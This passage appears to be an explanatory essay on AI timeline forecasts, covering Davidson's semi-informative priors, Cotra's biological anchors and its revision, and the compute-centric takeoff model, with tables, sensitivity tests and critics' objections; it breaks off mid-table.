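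Davidson needed a normal rate of growth to carry p over from the first version, and used 4.3% a year, the rate at which the American research workforce grew between 1930 and 2014. A field growing at that rate gets one trial a year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI gets about 2.6 trials a year. That makes roughly 164 failures by 2020 and 41 more trials by 2036. With p at 1/300, the formula gives 8.1%. Davidson's finer calculation gives 7.9%, nearly double the calendar-year figure. Davidson's sources put the growth rate of AI research anywhere from 3% to 21%, which would give forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

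The third version counts each 1% rise in the computation used for the largest AI system so far. To convert research into computation, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 44, or about five and a half halvings, while total research roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of computation, but admits that the isolated forecaster isn't strictly allowed to know this. With p at 1/300, the forecast is 7% if the largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

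Davidson's central estimate for this version is higher, at 15%, because it also draws on estimates of the computation in a human lifetime and in evolution, which Ajeya Cotra's model uses much more fully. One of these variants gives about 17%, even though it makes the very demanding assumption that there is only an even chance of AGI by the time a training run uses as much computation as the whole of evolution. Its estimate is this high because it counts no trials until a training run exceeds the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks. That had happened only recently, so there were few failures to count against AGI.

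### The headline range and what moves it

For the final forecast, Davidson combined the three versions and gave some weight to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He chose the starting weights by intuition, then reduced the weight on versions that gave a high probability of AGI by 2020, because it had not arrived.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, for calendar years | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
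| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Weight on a late start | 0% | 15% | 80% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson considers the outer two columns quite extreme, since several inputs change together between the columns. Even in the high column, AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2100. This helps explain why the model-based forecasts in Epoch AI's review have a late combined median, because Epoch AI rated Davidson's model the best of those that rely on broad historical comparisons and gave it 28% of the weight.

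Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the calendar-year forecast. Raising p from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast for 2036 by six. When p is 1/300, starting the count in 2000 instead of 1956 removes 44 years of failure but only raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. When p is 1/100, the same change has a larger effect, raising the forecast from 8.9% to 12%. With p at 1/300 and a 1956 start, halving the number of virtual successes makes each failure count for more and lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.6%.

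A very early start date lowers the forecast much less if ancient years count for less than modern ones. If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since then, weighting every year equally cuts the forecast to 0.2%. But technology changed far more slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 amount to only 139 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is about 3%.

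Under this formula, failure has little effect when p is 1/1000, since 64 years without AGI reduce the annual chance only from 1/1000 to 1/1064. In 1956, somebody with that p would have given a 94% chance to there being no AGI by 2020, and somebody with a p of 1/100 would have given it 61%, so neither should have been very surprised. A forecaster who was evenly split between the two views in 1956 should have moved only to 61% on 1/1000 and 39% on 1/100 by 2020.

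Past failure counts heavily against optimistic forecasts. Because 1/p can't be less than 1, the calendar-year formula can't give a probability of AGI by 2036 above 20%, however easy AGI looked in 1956. The formula has no corresponding lower limit. Davidson concludes that decades of failure aren't enough to justify a forecast much below 5%, which also requires either an assumption, made before counting those failures, that AGI is extremely hard, or evidence from outside the model.

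The choice of p affects the forecast less when trials are frequent. On the most favourable assumptions about computation, a p of 1/3000 gives 8.1% and a p of 1/50 gives 26%, a ratio of about three. With calendar years as trials, the same values give 0.5% and 12%. A sceptic's forecast can therefore depend as much on the choice of trial as on p.

Raising p can lower the forecast instead of raising it if the model allows that AGI might be impossible. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility, raising p from 1/50 to 1/10 lowers the calendar-year forecast from 7.9% to 5.9%, because 64 years of failure are stronger evidence of impossibility when p is higher.

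### Why no benchmark result can change the forecast

The calendar-year model has now run for almost six more years. If AGI doesn't arrive this month, there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, and with p at 1/300 the chance for the following year will have fallen from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. The chance of AGI by 2036 will have fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years remain. The rapid growth in METR's time horizons has not affected these figures. An AI that could do half of all cognitive work wouldn't affect them either, since the year would still count as a failure. Such an AI could change the forecasts of the other two versions, but only if it attracted more researchers or more spending on computation. Neither version accounts for AI speeding up research, which Davidson added in a later model.

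This fails the test of whether a forecast responds to evidence that ought to matter, but Davidson left that evidence out on purpose. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter account of the model, Davidson argues that anyone who maps out the steps to AGI has to make difficult judgements and may be wrong about which steps are necessary. Historical comparisons give forecasters a starting point that doesn't depend on those judgements and that they can then adjust up or down. Davidson never offered the 8% as an all-things-considered forecast, and concedes that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important.

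The model allows one adjustment for the state of AI. A forecaster who is sure that AGI won't arrive before some date can count the years up to then as failures in advance. Ruling it out through 2025 lowered Davidson's central forecast for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. This adjustment can only lower the forecast, so someone impressed by recent progress has to raise it by judgement or use a different model.

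Davidson also says the approach stops being useful once people can measure both how far they have come towards a goal and how fast they are moving, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. METR's time-horizon trend measures how fast AI is improving, but how far it has to go is unknown because the required horizon H* is still a guess. There is therefore still some reason to want a forecast that doesn't depend on H*, though much less than in 2021, before METR published its trend.

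### Objections and replies

Some of the reviewers' complaints concern how the report handles its assumptions. Hanson (2020), in *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, contrasts papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them, so that readers have to search for them. One assumption worth finding is the start date, which accounts for part of the difference between the central forecasts of 8% with trials defined by researchers and 15% with trials defined by computation. The 15% puts half its weight on a late start, while the 8% puts none. With a 1956 start and the exchange rate from image recognition, computation gives about 10%.

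Another reviewer disliked using a single probability distribution, because it can give the same 50% for a coin known to be fair and for a coin of unknown bias. The number of virtual successes partly deals with this, since two forecasters can both start with a p of 1/300 while the less confident one uses fewer virtual successes and so updates more on each failure. Forecasters still have to choose that number, and Davidson chose it largely by asking which updates seemed reasonable.

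One objection is that the same method would give a decent chance of finding the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs would be different: a much lower p, an earlier start, few people working on it and more weight on impossibility. That is a fair defence of the formula, but it relies on the person choosing the inputs to distinguish the two cases. Davidson also concedes that these choices are too rough to change much if the definition of AGI becomes slightly easier or harder to meet. The model is therefore a poor tool for separating milestones as close together as an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher.

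The most obvious objection is that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Later work builds on earlier work, and nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson agrees that the assumption is false but argues that it barely affects the result, and returned to the issue in reply to a review by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. To test the effect, Davidson built a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%. AGI became much less likely in the early years, as it should. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. A version in which the steps had to come in order also agreed with the original to within about a factor of two after 50 years.

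These checks support Davidson's claim that the inputs matter more than the shape of the curve, but only for a forecaster who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. The versions Davidson tested allow for the possibility that only one is missing. If the forecaster knows that more are missing, the probability of AGI falls sharply. Using Laplace's p of 1/2 for each achievement, Davidson finds a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if one is missing, 4% if two are and 0.8% if three are.

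## Cotra's biological anchors: forecasting from the computing power of the brain

Davidson's isolated forecaster did not know how much computation intelligence requires. An older group of forecasts estimates this from the human brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated from the workings of the retina that the brain does about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match human intelligence, around 2010. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put the brain at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. That was too early, since Nvidia's best consumer graphics card that year cost $1,600 and ran at less than a hundredth of that speed at standard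 precision. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, also reasoned from the growth of computing power. At the end of 2011 Legg gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI and 2028 as the mean.

A computer as fast as a brain is no use without the right program, and developers now produce that program by training, which takes far more computation than running it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy therefore forecasts when a developer could afford the computation to train a transformative AI, meaning one that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described this effect as making the economy grow ten times faster.

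### From the brain to a training requirement

Cotra took the brain's speed from a study by Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, whose central estimate was 10^15 operations per second, with 10^13 to 10^17 plausible. A person takes about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, to mature, so the brain does about 10^24 operations in that time. Cotra started from this figure for the "lifetime anchor" but raised it to about 10^28, because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones and because a low figure would have implied that systems already trained by 2020 had a good chance of being transformative.

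The estimate based on evolution is much larger, at about 10^41 operations. It adds up the computation of our ancestors since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 of them were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

Most of the weight goes to three anchors in between, which ask what it would take to train a neural network that runs on about as much computation as a brain:

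training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time an AI takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of data points depends on the size of the network, and Cotra estimated it from how data needs had grown with size in existing systems. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network made it better or worse. A network that predicts the next word gets this feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run a company might not get it for years. Cotra called the effective horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report and split it into three ranges. It differs from METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI can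 complete after training.

The table gives the medians and weights from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of the report.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles one person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and years per data point | 10^33 | 10% |
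| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats the work of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

Each anchor is a wide distribution around its median. All the requirements assume the algorithms of 2020.

### From a requirement to a date

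Three trends determine when developers can afford the computation that an anchor requires. Cotra assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP, a ceiling based on the cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Cotra also estimated that a dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020 and that this number would double every two and a half years until it had grown a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit, with both the rate and the limit varying by anchor.

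The table applies a simplified version of the model to the medium-horizon anchor, for which Cotra assumed the requirement would halve every two years and fall at most a thousandfold. In this version, every trend runs at a constant rate until it reaches its limit. US GDP starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3% a year.

| Year | Spending on the largest run | Operations per dollar | Operations a developer can afford | Operations required |
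|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2030 | $6 billion | 1.6 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^27 | 9 × 10^32 |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^29 | 1.7 × 10^32 |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^31 |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 1.0 × 10^20 | 4.5 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

In 2025 the requirement is more than ten million times what a developer can afford. It first becomes affordable in 2043. The same calculation gives 2027 for the lifetime anchor, 2038 for the short horizon, 2040 for the genome and 2055 for the long horizon. The evolution anchor's requirement is still unaffordable in 2100.

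The model calculates the probability for a given year by finding the share of each anchor's distribution that falls within the computation affordable by then, multiplying it by the anchor's weight and adding up the results. According to Epoch AI, Cotra's full version gives about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and passes 50% in 2052. The probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050 but only 0.6 points a year after that, because spending can then grow no faster than the economy and algorithms are approaching their limits.

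Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She thought the model probably overstated the chance of an early arrival, because obstacles such as regulation could delay it. She also thought it probably understated the chance of a late arrival, because researchers would by then have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### Which inputs move the median

The long-horizon anchor requires 100,000 times as much computation as the short-horizon anchor, but its date is only 17 years later, because affordable computation grows exponentially and Cotra allowed more room for better algorithms where the requirement was higher. The extreme anchors affect the median even less. Raising the evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 would not change the median, because neither amount is affordable by 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger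 Scott Alexander observes that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the forecast.

The extreme anchors affect the tails of the forecast. The evolution anchor and the 10% that Cotra reserved for "none of these" account for at least 15 of the 22 percentage points of probability that fall after 2100. Moving weight from one side of the medium anchor to the other would also shift the median.

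The growth rates can matter much more than the anchors. These are the results of changing them in the simplified model, for the medium-horizon anchor:

| Change | Year it becomes affordable |
|---|---|
| None | 2043 |
| Ten times as many operations per dollar from the start | 2039 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years instead of every two | 2056 |
| Algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year, with the same limit | 2043 |
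| Same algorithmic rate as Cotra's, but no limit | 2041 |
| Algorithms become 3 times as efficient every year, with no limit | 2032 |

Slower spending delays the milestone by 13 years. Faster algorithmic progress alone makes no difference, because under Cotra's assumptions algorithms reach the thousandfold limit in 2040, before the requirement becomes affordable. At the faster rate, they reach the same limit in 2026. Removing the limit alone brings the milestone forward by about two years, but removing it and speeding up algorithmic progress brings it forward by 11, so varying one input at a time would miss most of the effect.

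The spending rate of 8.4 years comes from a test of the model with other people's inputs. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet without changing the anchors. The superforecasters expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, instead of every 2.5, and spending to grow much more slowly. These inputs moved the model's median from 2050 to about 2090, with spending growth contributing most to the difference.

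Hadshar also calls the model very sensitive to the distribution of training requirements. This can be reconciled with Alexander's result, because Alexander removed anchors from both ends of the distribution, which leaves the middle in place. Shifting the whole distribution so that every requirement was a thousand times lower would bring the milestone years closer on any plausible trend.

The superforecasters' inputs included a forecast that the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch AI's estimates had already exceeded that figure in 2023. The superforecasters also did not believe the model's result. With their inputs, it gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while their own forecast was 3.75% for a milestone defined as 15% annual economic growth.

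### Whether the brain says anything about the date

In an essay written as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Kurzweil and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky rejects the whole approach. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they know almost nothing about the other two. Yudkowsky compares the method to predicting that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because a brain runs on 20 watts. Nobody would take that prediction seriously, because AIs and brains use energy so differently, and Yudkowsky sees no reason to think they use computation more similarly.

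On this view, an estimate based on the most efficient method known today is predictably too high, because researchers keep learning and will probably find more efficient ones. Wide error bars don't solve this problem, because the errors are not equally likely in both directions.

Yudkowsky thought the term for growing knowledge in Cotra's model was far too small. If the computing requirement halves every two to three years, algorithms became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. The techniques of 2006 should therefore have been able to match any AI of 2021 if given 50 times its computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with several layers.

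In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argued that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how developers will build transformative AI. Cotra had estimated when one brute-force method would become affordable, and developers might well find a cheaper one first. In a second essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the criticisms people have made but still finds the method useful for setting bounds on AI timelines.

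This defence is reasonable, but it gives up much of what people used the calculation for. If the brute-force route sets a late limit, the median should come earlier than the model's 50% point, but Cotra's median was almost the same as that point. The limit is also uncertain. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that evolution needed an environment as well as brains, and that simulating one could take a great deal of computation that the anchor leaves out.

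Yudkowsky expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculation obsolete. Alexander thinks events have mostly favoured Cotra on this point, because by early 2026 progress had instead come largely from more computation and steadily improving methods. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes this. Since about 2024 developers have improved their systems by letting them reason for longer before answering, which adds capability without a larger training run, and the essay argues that this is exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. One reader replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Either way, Yudkowsky was right that the 2050 forecast was probably too late, and he gave a reason to expect an error in that direction.

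### The weights are judgements

Cotra chose the weights of 30% for the medium-horizon anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor by judgement rather than from experiments. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note that accompanied the report, she described the numbers as "very much in flux" and many of the inputs as not well pinned down.

Alexander's observation that the extremes cancel is a partial defence, because the median then doesn't depend much on the strangest anchors. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* replies that cancellation hides the problem. Averaging helps when several sound methods measure the same thing with some noise. If a calculation has five inputs, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly offset each other and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. Averaging doesn't help if one input has nothing to do with the question. The essay compares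 Cotra's report to an economic forecast of 2.5% growth whose tails come from the Second Coming and the arrival of generous aliens. The tails might cancel, but a prime minister who learned where they came from would stop trusting the 2.5% as well.

The comparison is exaggerated, as the essay says. Evolution produced intelligence, so the computation it used is at least relevant to how hard a blind search would be. But the objection shows that a stable median is not evidence that the anchors are right. The median would be just as stable if the central anchor were wrong by a factor of a thousand, provided the others were spread evenly around it.

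Recent AI systems allow a rough check on the lifetime anchor, which is the lowest. An estimate quoted in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence* puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, at more than 10^26 operations. If algorithms had become three times as efficient every year since 2020, training an equally capable model with 2020 methods would have taken more than 2 × 10^28 operations, which is above the lifetime anchor's median. GPT-4.5 did not transform the economy, so this is some evidence against that anchor. The other anchors are still far above this amount of computation.

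Alexander also thinks that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds and have not become transformative. This seems to confuse the two kinds of horizon. A system that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with feedback every second or so, may still be able to complete a task that takes a person several hours. If so, METR's results make short-horizon training look more promising.

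### Cotra's revision of 2022

Two years after the report, Cotra moved the median from 2050 to about 2040 and raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that Cotra now thought it would be enough for an AI to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could then help to automate everything else. In the report, Cotra had assumed that a transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially in science.

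This also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had expected that a transformative AI would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that teaching it this would require very long training episodes. An AI that only had to write and test code could learn from the enormous amount of existing code. Cotra therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly brain size.

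One correction fixed a factual error in the report, whose 2020 figure for operations per dollar was nearly ten times too low. The report had used the rental price of a chip that was about to become outdated, ignored the discounts that large companies get and assumed that developers would use only a third of a chip's capacity. In the simplified model, correcting the figure brings the medium-horizon date forward by four years.

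Cotra also expected AI to attract more research spending and to start speeding up research. Davidson later modelled this using Cotra's training requirements. But Cotra did not simply raise the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, which turned out to be the least accurate input.

### How wrong the inputs were

Alexander relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections of what companies planned next. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but did not account for developers training for longer. Their largest error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year. Algorithms actually improved by about 200% a year, or threefold, which agrees with the rate in Epoch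 AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

Dividing 10.7 by 3.6 gives a total error of about a factor of three per year. Algorithms account for a factor of 2.3 and physical computation for a factor of 1.3, so algorithms contributed about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

Cotra's rate came mainly from the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two to three and a half years, arguing that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a transformative AI that didn't exist yet. Later research found that progress can differ tenfold between tasks, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements. Image recognition was an easy task by then, so the adjustment went in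 the wrong direction. The adjustment wasn't the main problem, though, because a halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year, which would also have been much too low.

When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. The simplified version of Cotra's model gives the same year for the medium-horizon anchor if computation grows 3.6-fold a year from 2025, algorithms improve threefold and nothing limits them. Alexander takes this as a sign that Cotra's framework was sound and that one or two bad inputs spoiled the result. Because 2030 has not arrived, the corrected forecast can only be compared with what other forecasters now believe. It agrees with them, but this is weaker support than agreement with events would be, particularly since some of them learned from Cotra's model.

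### Whether the structure made the error easy to find

Because the report listed its inputs, Crox could compare them with data one at a time. Some readers had questioned the algorithmic forecast before the data came in. The blogger Nostalgebraist, whose main complaint was that the model depended on Moore's law continuing, remarked in passing that this forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. By 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. In December of that year Epoch AI published an estimate that the computation required was halving every nine months, which means algorithms were improving 2.5-fold a year.

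Cotra had warned readers about this input, admitting to having "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". But Cotra also described the forecasts of hardware prices as the most likely to be "knowably mistaken", and those turned out to be fairly accurate apart from the starting value. Readers therefore could not have told from the warnings which input to check first.

Because the inputs were open, people could also substitute their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 project, recalls changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet at the time to a more plausible value and getting a median of around 2030. A critic argued that the same model could produce 2030 or 2050, and asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition had come first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed the intuition, but accepted that people often fit models to what they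 already believe.

Hobbhahn pointed out that Cotra gave the training requirement a distribution covering many orders of magnitude but entered the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress as single numbers. This made the error more damaging, because the model left out uncertainty about the inputs that later changed the forecast date. It also helps explain why the model gave only about a 10% chance of arrival by 2031. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis with proper ranges would have shown how important these inputs were.

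A sensitivity analysis would have had to vary the limits on algorithmic progress as well as the rate, because someone who tested only the rate would have concluded that it didn't matter. When Hadshar lengthened the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 years to 2.7, the output hardly changed. The simplified model behaves the same way, because algorithms reach the thousandfold limit before the requirement becomes affordable at both Cotra's rate and the rate Epoch AI measured.

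## The Full Takeoff Model and GATE: adding AI's effect on its own development

In Cotra's model, algorithms improve at a rate that the forecaster sets in advance, however capable AI becomes. But an AI that can write code or help design chips can also help build its successor, which can then do more of the research and speed up progress again. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) simulates this feedback with the Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI turned into code.

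Davidson mainly wanted to know how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from reorganising their work around the AI and could do so within a year. The simulation also gives a date when AI could readily automate all human cognitive work, which may be well before it does.

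### The training requirement and the gap

One of the two inputs that determine how much an AI can automate is the training requirement, the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson took Cotra's distribution and raised it tenfold, because doing every task is harder than transforming the economy. His best guess is 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms.

The effective-compute gap is the ratio between this requirement and the effective compute needed for an AI that can do 20% of tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. Davidson's best guess is 10^4, so the 20% level needs 10^32 operations. The evidence for this guess is thin. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, which would make the gap about 10^5. Extrapolating from the relationship between brain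 size and IQ gives only about 10^2. Davidson considers anything from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

### Combining people and AI

Once AI can do some of the research, the model needs a rule for adding its work to that of people. Davidson used a standard one from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. In a simplified form, it is

research per year = [f × (A/f)^ρ + (1 − f) × (L/(1 − f))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

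Here f is the share of tasks that AI does, A is the amount of AI labour, measured in human workers, and L is the number of people. The formula spreads AI labour evenly over the automated tasks and people evenly over the rest. The number ρ sets how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage on another. If ρ is 1, the formula reduces to A + L, and a surplus of programmers fully compensates for a lack of people to choose experiments. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarcest kind of work limits the total. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, based on evidence that Davidson calls only weakly relevant.

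Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks in a laboratory. The researchers can now concentrate on the other half, so if AI merely matches their output on each task, the laboratory does twice as much research. With unlimited AI labour it does eight times as much, but no more than that, because people still do half of the tasks. In general, with ρ at −0.5, the increase lies between 1/(1 − f) and 1/(1 − f)^3:

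| Share of tasks automated | AI matches people on each task | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The full model also includes research inputs that neither people nor AI workers can replace, such as laboratory equipment in hardware research and computation for experiments in software research. These inputs limit how fast research can progress even when AI does all the thinking. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without extra equipment would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold.

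### Ideas get harder to find

More research does not produce proportionally faster progress, because researchers make the easiest improvements first. Davidson's equation for this goes back to the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × R^λ

S is the efficiency of AI software, R is the research done per year and θ is a constant that sets the scale. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers produces less than twice the progress, for example because they duplicate each other's work.

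When λ is 1, the equation makes software efficiency proportional to cumulative research raised to the power 1/φ. Davidson estimated from past data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research brings about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so φ is 0.8. For hardware, the figure is about five doublings, so φ is 0.2. The software estimate is less reliable because measurements of past software progress vary widely and the growth of research spending is uncertain.

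This estimate also determines whether the feedback can sustain itself. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ − φ). If λ is 1, progress keeps accelerating when φ is 0.8 but slows down when φ is 1.2, even with AI doing all the research. Davidson thinks acceleration is more likely than not, but accepts that a shortage of computation for experiments could prevent it.

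### Once around the loop

To see the equations work together, suppose that a company has just trained an AI with 10^32 effective operations, enough to do 20% of its research tasks, and that AI had not helped with research before. Cumulative software research has been growing by 25% a year, so software has been improving at 1.25 × 25%, or 31% a year, and doubling in efficiency every 27 months. (All these rates compound continuously.)

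If AI labour is plentiful, the company now does 1.95 times as much research. Software efficiency initially grows at 61% a year, a rate that would double it in 14 months. After a year, the software is 1.74 times as efficient, compared with 1.37 times without AI's help. If spending on training and the number of operations per dollar also each double every three years, together they multiply the training operations by 1.59 over the year. The next AI then gets about 2.8 × 10^32 effective operations.

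In Davidson's program, the share of tasks AI can do reaches 50% at about 5 × 10^33 operations. If we draw a straight line on a logarithmic scale between that point and the 20% level, the new AI can do about 28% of tasks. That raises the research multiplier from 1.95 to about 2.6. The company's human research effort has grown by 28%, so in total it now does 74% more research per year than it did twelve months earlier. But software growth rises only from 61% to 68% a year, because the extra research has used up some of the easier ideas. Software's doubling time falls from 14 months to 12, and the company starts the next round.

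This example exaggerates the effect because it uses the upper limit for AI labour and ignores the computation that experiments need. Davidson's model includes both restrictions, along with AI's effect on chip design and on economic growth, which pays for larger training runs. Davidson also assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it could readily automate 6% of tasks, and investment then accelerates. With the best-guess inputs, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI contributes nothing to research or the economy and about five if it does. Compared with Cotra's approach, the feedback brings full automation forward by roughly six years, and faster growth in spending adds about two more.

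### What the published tests found

Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times. It drew each input from a distribution with half the probability between Davidson's conservative figure and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive figure. It linked some inputs, for example by making fast growth in software spending more likely when hardware spending grew fast. It redrew most inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This rough backcast cut the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000.

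Epoch AI then repeated the exercise with a much lower distribution for the training requirement.

| Chance of full automation | Requirement based on Cotra's (median about 10^36) | Lower requirement (median about 10^31) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 |

Lowering the requirement by a factor of 100,000 moves the median by ten years, or about two years for each factor of ten. The date therefore depends heavily on this requirement, which Davidson took from Cotra and which nobody can measure before AI reaches the milestone. All 10,000 runs also use the same equations, which leave out delays in putting AI to use and assume that people move immediately to tasks AI can't do. Davidson expects that correcting either would give a later date for full automation.

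A separate test varied one input at a time from its conservative to its aggressive value. The training requirement mattered most and the effective-compute gap came second. The penalty for running more research in parallel (λ) and the returns to software research came next, followed by how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy. The strength of the bottleneck from tasks AI can't yet do and the extent to which longer thinking can replace training came last on Davidson's list of important inputs. In *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI calls this test a "superficial sensitivity analysis".

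The ranking is for the length of takeoff, and changing an input can affect the arrival date quite differently. If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation sooner, because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of effective compute. Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, written partly for people who reject the model's framework, presents this as a general lesson. One critic objected that it holds only if the causes of a slow takeoff are unrelated to the other inputs. For instance, practical obstacles to automating difficult jobs could widen the gap and also make AI less useful in research. Some combinations of inputs would then produce both a slower takeoff and a later arrival date.

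The same critic found a stranger result by changing two inputs together. Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson thought, but doesn't change the figure for the easiest 20%. That shouldn't make the easiest tasks any easier. In the model it does, and investors wake up about two and a half years earlier. The code shows why. The program places every point on the automation curve by taking the seventh root of the gap and dividing the training requirement by powers of it:

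| Share of tasks AI can do | Best guess | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
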